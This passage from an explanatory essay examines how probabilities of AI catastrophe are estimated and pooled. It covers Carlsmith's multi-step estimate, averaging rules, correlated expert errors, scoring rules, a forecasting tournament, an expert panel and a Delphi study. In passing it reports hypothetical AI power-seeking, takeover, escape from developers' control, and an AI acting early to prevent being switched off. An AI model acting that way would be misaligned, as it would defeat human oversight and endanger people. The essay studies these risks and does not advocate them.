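| Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
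| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's total of 5% is about 25 times the superforecasters' 0.2%, but the totals alone don't show where they disagree. The first four steps multiply to 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters, so they almost agree about the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by AI that seeks power. They disagree about whether people could contain it, and about whether permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith considers largely a question of ethics.

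Critics can also dispute one step without estimating a total of their own. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for power-seeking AI needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. A reader who accepts this might lower the probability of the third step from 40% to 4%, which would cut Carlsmith's total to about 0.5%. The argument wouldn't justify lowering it to zero, because a claim that nobody has established can still be true.

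Carlsmith discusses at length how multiplying steps can mislead. One problem is that people estimating a later step find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world turns out to be careless with AI. A serious failure and a subsequent loss of control each have a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Someone who considers the two events separately will give each 50% and multiply to get 25%. The right answer is 41% (half of 81% plus half of 1%), because a serious failure is a sign that the world is careless, which makes losing control more likely.

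The superforecasters' figures may show this mistake. Their estimates for the individual steps multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate of the overall probability was 1%. Part of the gap could also come from taking the median separately for each step, since the median forecaster on one step may not be the median forecaster on the next. Adding steps also tends to lower the result, because people hesitate to write 99% even where they should. Carlsmith again got about 5% with a three-step version, but he admits that he was already used to the longer one. He also notes that a catastrophe could happen by a route that skips some of the steps, so the product is a minimum.

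He had little confidence in the 5%. When he tried optimistic and pessimistic figures for each step, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Splitting the question into steps does allow evidence to inform some of them. AI has advanced so much since 2021 that a reader might now put the first step at 95%, which would raise Carlsmith's total to about 7.5%. Experiments on current models are relevant to the third step. But nobody has a reference class or a theory for the fifth step, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies there. That step contributes most to the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, whose estimates for it differ by a factor of eight.

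### Ranges in place of points

If the figure for each step is a guess, giving a range may be more honest. Bates does this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and arrives at a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. But Bates would rather not report an average, warning that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to conclude that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

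Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe needs two steps, and that the probability of each is equally likely to be 2% or 50%. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.04%, 1%, 1% or 25%, with all four cases equally likely. The median is 1%, and in three of the four cases the risk is no higher than that. But the mean is 6.8%, because the 25% case pulls it up.

Someone who has to choose a lottery ticket today should treat the catastrophe as 6.8% likely because they don't know which of the four cases they are in, though Bates is right that the mean of 6.8% describes none of them. "The risk is probably low" and "the probability is 6.8%" are both true here, and people who quote only the first will underinsure.

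Unlike a point estimate, a range shows how unsure the forecaster is, but its ends are also guesses. Nobody can check whether Carlsmith's range should have run from 1% to 40% or from 0.01% to 90%, so Narayanan and Kapoor could make the same argument against its ends.

### Three ways to average five estimates

Suppose a legislator asks five experts how likely a particular catastrophe is by a particular date, and they answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Pooling combines these answers into one probability by a stated rule, and the result depends heavily on the rule.

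The mean is 86.1 ÷ 5 = 17.2%, and the median is 5%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps to calculate. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p ÷ (1 − p).

| Probability | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 ÷ 0.999 = 0.0010 |
| 1% | 0.01 ÷ 0.99 = 0.0101 |
| 5% | 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.0526 |
| 20% | 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5 |

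The five odds multiply to about 0.0000002. The fifth root of that is 0.0457, or odds of about 1 to 22. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, which gives 0.0457 ÷ 1.0457 = 4.4%.

Changing one answer shows how differently the rules behave.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| The lowest becomes one in a million | 17.2% | 5% | 1.1% |
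| The highest becomes 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |

The mean changes little when a low answer becomes even lower. The expert who said 60% contributes 12 of its 17.2 percentage points. The geometric mean is sensitive to both very low and very high answers, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero regardless of the other four. The median is the middle answer, so it stays the same when the highest answer rises or the lowest falls. This protects it from exaggeration but also discards what the experts with extreme answers may know.

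Each rule suits a different situation. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean. If one of the five experts is right, the others add nothing, and the legislator can't tell which one is right, then each answer has a one in five chance of being right. In that case the mean is exactly correct. The geometric mean makes more sense if an extreme answer usually reflects strong evidence. It treats a fall from 1% to 0.1% as about as big a change as a fall from 50% to 9%.

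The post also shows that the geometric mean can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Three experts consider three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean then gives each event 32.5%, or 97.5% in total, while the arithmetic mean gives each a third.

Readers replied with the example of a lottery ticket. If nine people put its chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the mean is about one in 100, and a buyer who relies on it will lose a lot of money. But another reader described nine people who give tiny odds that a particular genetic sequence will turn up in a virus that infects them this year, and a tenth who has looked the sequence up and found it in every variant of the Covid-19 virus. The numbers are the same as for the lottery, but this time the outlier is right.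 No rule can distinguish the two cases without information about where the estimates came from.

Commenters on the post report that the geometric mean and the median both beat the arithmetic mean on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a site where people forecast public events. Forecasts on those questions can be checked against outcomes, which isn't yet possible for forecasts of extinction. Giving more weight to people who have been more accurate in the past may also help, if their accuracy on such questions carries over to extinction.

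For these five experts, the arithmetic mean of the estimates is about four times the geometric mean. Anyone who publishes a pooled p(doom) should say which rule they used to combine the estimates, and preferably choose that rule before seeing them.

### When opinion falls into camps

A pooled estimate is most misleading when no expert's own estimate is close to it. Suppose 51 out of 100 experts say 0.1% and the other 49 say 60%. The median is 0.1%, but if two experts switch from 0.1% to 60%, it becomes 60%. The same switch moves the mean only from 29.5% to 30.6%, but none of the experts gave an estimate near 30%.

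The two camps probably disagree about something specific, such as whether people could contain a system that had begun to seek power. Evidence on that point would change one camp's estimates a lot, but a legislator who has seen only "30%" won't know to look for it. A chart of all hundred answers would make the split obvious. If there isn't room for a chart, the share of experts who answered above 10% and the share who answered below 1% would be more useful to the legislator than any average.

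### A hundred experts who read the same books

Averaging experts' estimates can't remove an error they all share, and experts who have read the same books and learned from the same people probably share some errors.

Statisticians can put a number on this. Suppose that n experts are equally accurate and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is 0 if their errors have nothing to do with each other and 1 if they always make the same error. If one expert's error has variance σ², the average of all n has an error variance of

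σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n.

The average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For a hundred experts whose errors correlate at 0.3, the effective number of independent estimates is 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3.

| Experts asked | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
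|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

However many experts the legislator asks, the group is worth at most 1 ÷ ρ independent experts, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 experts to 1,000 adds almost nothing. Adding one equally good expert whose errors were unrelated to the group's would raise the group's worth from 3.3 to 4.3, provided the legislator gave that expert enough weight rather than an equal 1/101 share.

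*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) describes an extreme case of shared sources. The AI Impacts question was put to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their typical answer was about 10%, and asking them to reason for longer barely changed it. The paper warns that the answers "are not independent judgments", since the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Someone who added the models to a count of expert opinion could be counting the same few surveys hundreds of times.

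People's estimates of AI risk can be influenced by the people around them and by earlier forecasts. Carlsmith writes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are his friends and colleagues, and that they are "*heavily* selected" for worrying about it. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that forecasters will anchor on published medians and adjust them only slightly. Estimates would then converge without any new evidence, which readers could mistake for growing knowledge.

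Wide disagreement among experts doesn't prove that their estimates are independent. Five estimates can range from 0.1% to 60% and still all be too high, or all too low, because the experts have all missed the same thing, and the spread of the estimates reflects only the errors they don't share.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that combining forecasts of AI catastrophe improves them at all, because most forecasters may have the same biases. The formula shows only that correlated errors make averaging less useful. If experts' errors had a correlation of 0.3, averaging a hundred estimates would cut the typical error by about 45% compared with asking one expert, instead of the 90% expected if their errors were independent. The 0.3 is only an illustration. Measuring the real correlation requires comparing experts' answers with the truth, which is possible only for questions whose outcomes are already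 known.

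## How past forecasts about AI have fared

The dates for some forecasts about AI have passed, so people can compare them with what happened. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

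Suppose three people forecast whether AI will pass each of ten tests this year, and it passes five. Ann answers 50% every time. Ben answers 80% for five tests, and AI passes four of them. He answers 20% for the other five, and AI passes one. Carla sorts the tests as Ben does, but answers 99% and 1%.

| Forecaster | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 × 0.5² ÷ 10 | 0.25 |
| Ben | (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 | 0.16 |
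| Carla | (8 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.99²) ÷ 10 | 0.20 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events she called 50% likely happened, but her answers don't help anyone tell the tests apart. Carla knows as much as Ben but scores worse because she is overconfident.

Crowds of forecasters are often well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

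### Weighting experts by test questions

Pooling rules like the mean and the median treat all experts alike. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who taught at Delft University of Technology, developed a method called the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst asks the experts about the matter at hand and adds test questions from their field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst can look up. In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control, 48 experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

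Each expert gives three figures: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst then calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ),

where N is the number of test questions, pₖ is the share of true answers that interval k should contain, and sₖ is the share it did contain. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large through bad luck. Here are the scores of three invented experts who each answered ten questions:

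| True answers in each interval | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

The analyst multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. If these three gave equally narrow ranges, the top expert would get about 89% of the weight and the bottom one almost none. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 real applications were statistically accurate.

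Early evidence overstated the advantage of weighting experts by performance over weighting them equally. Performance weighting won in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and a colleague had judged the method by its own scoring formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Clemen took a preliminary look at how it performed on other questions in 14 studies. It won in nine, which could easily be chance.

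Later researchers used 80% of the test questions to set the weights and scored the result on the rest. Weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies in Colson and Cooke (2017), *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, and in 42 of 49 in Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. If weighting made no difference, the chance of 42 or more such results in 49 studies would be about two in ten million.

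Weighting did better than equal weights in these tests because it produced much narrower ranges. Its calibration was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, so a legislator who mainly fears being surprised might prefer equal weights. Cooke and his colleagues have a stake in his method's success, although they publish their data.

A simpler measure is how close the estimates came to the truth. For the ground beef question, the average of the experts' middle figures was 533. When the analysts combined the experts' whole ranges instead, the middle figure was close to 200, whether or not they weighted some experts more than others. Across all the studies, averaging the middle figures gave errors 65% larger than combining the ranges with those weights, and 46% larger than combining them with equal weights. So most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and combining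 them properly, and only a little from giving some experts more weight.

There is good evidence that some experts are better than others. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, and the shuffled panels differed too much from the real ones for luck to explain the experts' records.

Better experts are harder to identify from a short test. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, but many studies use about ten questions. Trying to identify the better experts is probably most worthwhile when some of the others are very poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used AI models as the experts and found that simple averages were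 competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added.

The calibration score assumes that the test questions are independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, objects that they often share a cause, so one surprise can push many true answers outside an expert's ranges. In simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. This problem is especially relevant to AI because most questions about AI's test scores depend on how fast the whole field advances, and a forecaster who misjudges that will get nearly all of them wrong.

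### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People's skill at forecasting human extinction can't be tested directly. The closest attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about the end of humanity, along with others that would resolve within a few years. They made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

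The organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasoning and accurate forecasts. Because they couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes on the long-range questions, they rewarded people there for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. This encourages careful thought about other people's views, but the views the group shares could still be wrong.

The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The table compares the superforecasters with the about 30 experts who specialised in AI, and is taken from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute.

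| What AI would cause | By | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The participants who doubted that AI would kill everyone mostly pointed to practical difficulties. They said that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would gain little by killing them, and that people would defend themselves. The worried participants replied that an AI could use many methods, including biological weapons and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. They also thought it might act early to prevent people from switching it off.

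Different expectations about AI progress explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, some participants gave new estimates, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even then, the experts' median was six times as high.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side "materially moved the other's views" in four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when they don't risk being proved embarrassingly wrong soon. This would explain why the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried the others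 were.

Some participants gave a more mundane explanation in comments on the institute's announcement. One, whose team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he or she had forgotten the question. Another doubted that comment threads were enough to explore the disagreements and wanted to set up calls. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore shows that tired strangers rarely persuade one another about AI through written comments, which is less discouraging than if argument had failed in general. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the gap did not close in a smaller project with more direct contact either, where the worried side started at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

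The choice of participants may also have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long prioritised preventing AI catastrophe, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Superforecasters who thought AI very unlikely to kill everyone still considered the danger neglected.

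### Thirty-eight answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI later achieved. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

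| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better, but their four successes weren't independent. As with Calleo's test questions, all four depended on how quickly language models improved, and the experts had expected faster improvement.

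The results for climate technology suggest another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had predicted $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, with the experts further off. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own subject, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

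Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors the no-change rule. The same rule would correctly predict human survival every year before an extinction, but it could never predict the extinction.

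Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median slightly outperformed the no-change rule but did not outperform the trend. This is good evidence for pooling forecasts, at least on questions like these.

The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks to humanity were all close to zero. This undermines both the argument for trusting the superforecasters' 0.38% because they are good at forecasting and the argument for giving the experts' 3% more trust because they were less wrong about AI. Skill may still matter for long-term questions, since 38 results, many of them related, measure it only roughly.

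People on both sides have looked for other signs of who is right. Participants who best predicted one another's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But a reader of the institute's announcement noted that some top performers in a separate forecasting contest put AI risk above the average superforecaster's estimate. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample and that people who worry about AI are more likely to notice it.

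### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began asking a fixed group of people for new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Open Philanthropy helped fund the project, and one of its researchers is Arvind Narayanan, who thinks governments should ignore probabilities of AI catastrophe.

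The panel expected slower progress than the heads of the AI companies did. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance that people would describe AI progress in 2030 as "rapid" and a 28% chance that they would describe it as "slow", meaning that AI would still be close to its 2025 level. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI's model did so in 2026. On this question alone, an expert who said 60% would have a Brier score of 0.16. A quarter of the experts said less than 30%, which gives a score worse than 0.49.

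Forecasts about programming became outdated even faster. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, only two more than earlier models had solved between them. The forecast was still much too low, but the improvement was smaller than it looks in percentages.

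In April and May 2026 the panel again rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in the nine months since the first survey, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts expected this to happen by 2050 and the superforecasters by 2047.

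The same survey included forecasts of AI models' "time horizon", as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The record at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* acknowledges that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

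In November METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. That figure can't be compared directly with the panel's forecast, because it measures 50% success on new, harder tasks. But METR also found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Even one doubling since May would put the 80% figure above six hours, nearly twice what the median expert expected for December.

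The panel's forecasts of danger come from a survey in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least one event by 2050 that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the experts' estimates for a catastrophe in which AI leads to the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

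| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid case, the experts attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything on that scale could happen.

The experts' overall estimates were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts these with Amodei's 25%. It describes his figure as a chance of human extinction, but his own wording was broader.

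### Famous misses

People who want to discredit one side often list its worst predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September and counted four as misses. They deserve different verdicts:

- In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Both periods have passed and hospitals still need radiologists. He was wrong about the job, partly because it involves much more than reading scans.
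- Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. It wasn't.
- Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. That was wrong for the industry as a whole, but his own company's models now write the large majority of its code. He was too early.
- Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Some programmers did work with agents in 2025, and he had written "may", so a firm verdict is hard to justify.

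The ledger tracks the most publicised predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. None of the four failed predictions came from a sceptic.

Sceptics have also made forecasts that turned out wrong. In January 2022 LeCun argued that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He can still argue that they don't understand physics as people do, but this prediction failed. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top player, but DeepMind's AlphaGo did so two years later.

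Other sceptical remarks were right when people made them but later became outdated. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thinks that was probably true at the time, but that the models are close now.

Warnings of catastrophe are harder to score because they seldom have a date. OpenAI's fear that GPT-2 would be used for mass propaganda did have one, in effect, and it didn't come true. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world by 2030, which will be easy to settle. But a prediction that "AI could kill everyone" has no date when it can be checked, so someone who makes only such predictions can avoid a famous miss without building a record of accuracy.

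### The revisions of November 2026

METR's November report led several prominent people to shorten their timelines. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had estimated that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he said he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano predicted very rapid progress and a potential takeover by AI systems within six to 12 months, and called for a pause.

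The researcher Ege Erdil disagreed. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040. Still, a 20% chance within about two years would have sounded alarming to almost anyone in the 2022 tournament.

A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If Patel had expected to shorten his timeline by Christmas, he should have shortened it at once. The tournament's participants, the expert panel and the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have all revised towards faster progress, which suggests that their earlier forecasts were biased. Mowshowitz complains that many of the November revisions only made up for a failure to revise sooner. He also worries that some people are now overreacting,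 and he puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 below 50%.

Patel and Christiano were responding to much of the same news, so their revisions aren't independent. Patel's forecast is easier to score, because it should be fairly clear by 2031 whether he was right. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2027, Christiano can fairly reply that by "potential" he didn't mean "probable", unless he gave a probability.

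### From capability to danger

People who expected rapid progress have been closer to the truth since 2022 than people who didn't. Readers can use the panel's own figures to work out roughly how much this should raise their estimate of catastrophe. The panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A reader who gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and treats everything else as slow progress, would put the overall chance at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If the reader became certain that progress would be rapid, the estimate would rise to 10%. That is a large increase, but evidence about speed alone could not raise this reader's estimate to 60%.

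The tournament leads to a similar conclusion. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is a good reason to distrust their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk. But even when they assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070, they gave extinction only a 1% chance. The experts' 6% estimate reflects different beliefs about what such a system would do and whether people could stop it, and none of the 38 resolved questions tested those beliefs.

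Skill at forecasting one subject may not carry over to another, and Nardo (2026) gives an example in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, and he came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. His forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. Nardo thinks people like Kokotajlo have also been good at predicting misaligned behaviour, which is more relevant to danger than test scores are. But whether such behaviour ends in catastrophe also depends on how companies and governments respond, and Kokotajlo mostly got that part of the story wrong.

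More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. The experts gave a 9% chance, and the superforecasters 1%, that Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. That question also tests forecasts of capability. Forecasts of how often models escape their developers' control, how quickly people notice and whether governments then act would better test judgement about danger, and could also be scored within a few years.

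## Expert panels that deliberate and official scientific reports

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can check most forecasts of its dangers. They and their advisers often ask a group of experts to discuss the evidence and report the group's view. Discussion can correct mistakes that averaging the experts' separate opinions would leave in place. One expert may know something the others have missed, though discussion can also spread one expert's mistake to the whole group.

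### How a Delphi study works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of a discussion without holding a meeting. In meetings, junior people tend to defer to senior ones, and whoever speaks first can have too much influence. In a Delphi study, the experts don't know who gave which answer:

1. Each expert answers the questions alone and can add reasons.
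2. The organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
3. Each expert answers again, and can change the earlier answer or keep it.
4. The organisers repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop moving.

In one of RAND's first trials, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody knows the right answer, so the trial showed that the experts' estimates converged, but not whether they became more accurate.

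The method is good at exposing misunderstandings. If one expert takes "catastrophe" to mean extinction and another takes it to mean a stock market crash, their written reasons will probably reveal it. It is less good at preventing conformity, since people can follow an anonymous majority as easily as a famous professor. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 3%, 5%, 11% and 30%, and each then moves halfway towards the mean of 10%. Their new answers are 5.5%, 6.5%, 7.5%, 10.5% and 20%. The spread has halved, so the group looks more certain, although nobody has learned anything. The mean is still 10%, but the median has risen from 5% to 7.5%.

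Experts who disagree with the rest of a panel may get tired of defending their views and drop out, which makes the remaining answers look more alike. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first answers of the people who left and the people who stayed.

### 272 experts on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round study of 272 experts, conducted between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of risk, from fraud and loss of privacy to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret.

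For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. They did this once for "business as usual" and once on the assumption that companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. In later rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymous comments, along with summaries by an AI model. The team pre-filled each expert's previous answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. 214 people completed all three rounds.

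These are some of the average probabilities they gave to catastrophic harm:

| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached 10%, and even with precautions none of the 24 fell below 5%.

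An outcome counts as "catastrophic" here if it causes at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A "total surveillance state" or a power failure across several countries would also count. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the million-death threshold.

The severity scale also doesn't specify whether the $100 billion has to come from one event. A loss of $20 billion a year would reach it in five years, and one panellist reasoned about biased AI in terms of annual losses of about that size. Another asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The panellist's example was a formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so fewer of them get transplants. Some of those patients die waiting, but the alternative to the formula might be a blood test that their insurance doesn't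 cover.

The figures are also averages, which a worried minority can pull up, and the team reports that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The team tested for consensus on who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, but not on how severe the risks are. The experts mostly named users and the public as vulnerable, and developers and governments as responsible. On severity, "experts judged" in the study's headline findings refers only to the average answer.

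### Why every risk came out above 5%

It would be surprising if 24 such different risks each had at least a one in twenty chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with precautions. One is harm to AI systems themselves. None of the severity scale's ten areas of harm covered AI systems, and experts complained that they could not fit the question to the scale, but the estimate for this risk was still above 5%. Another is exposure to toxic content, which one panellist wrote was unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

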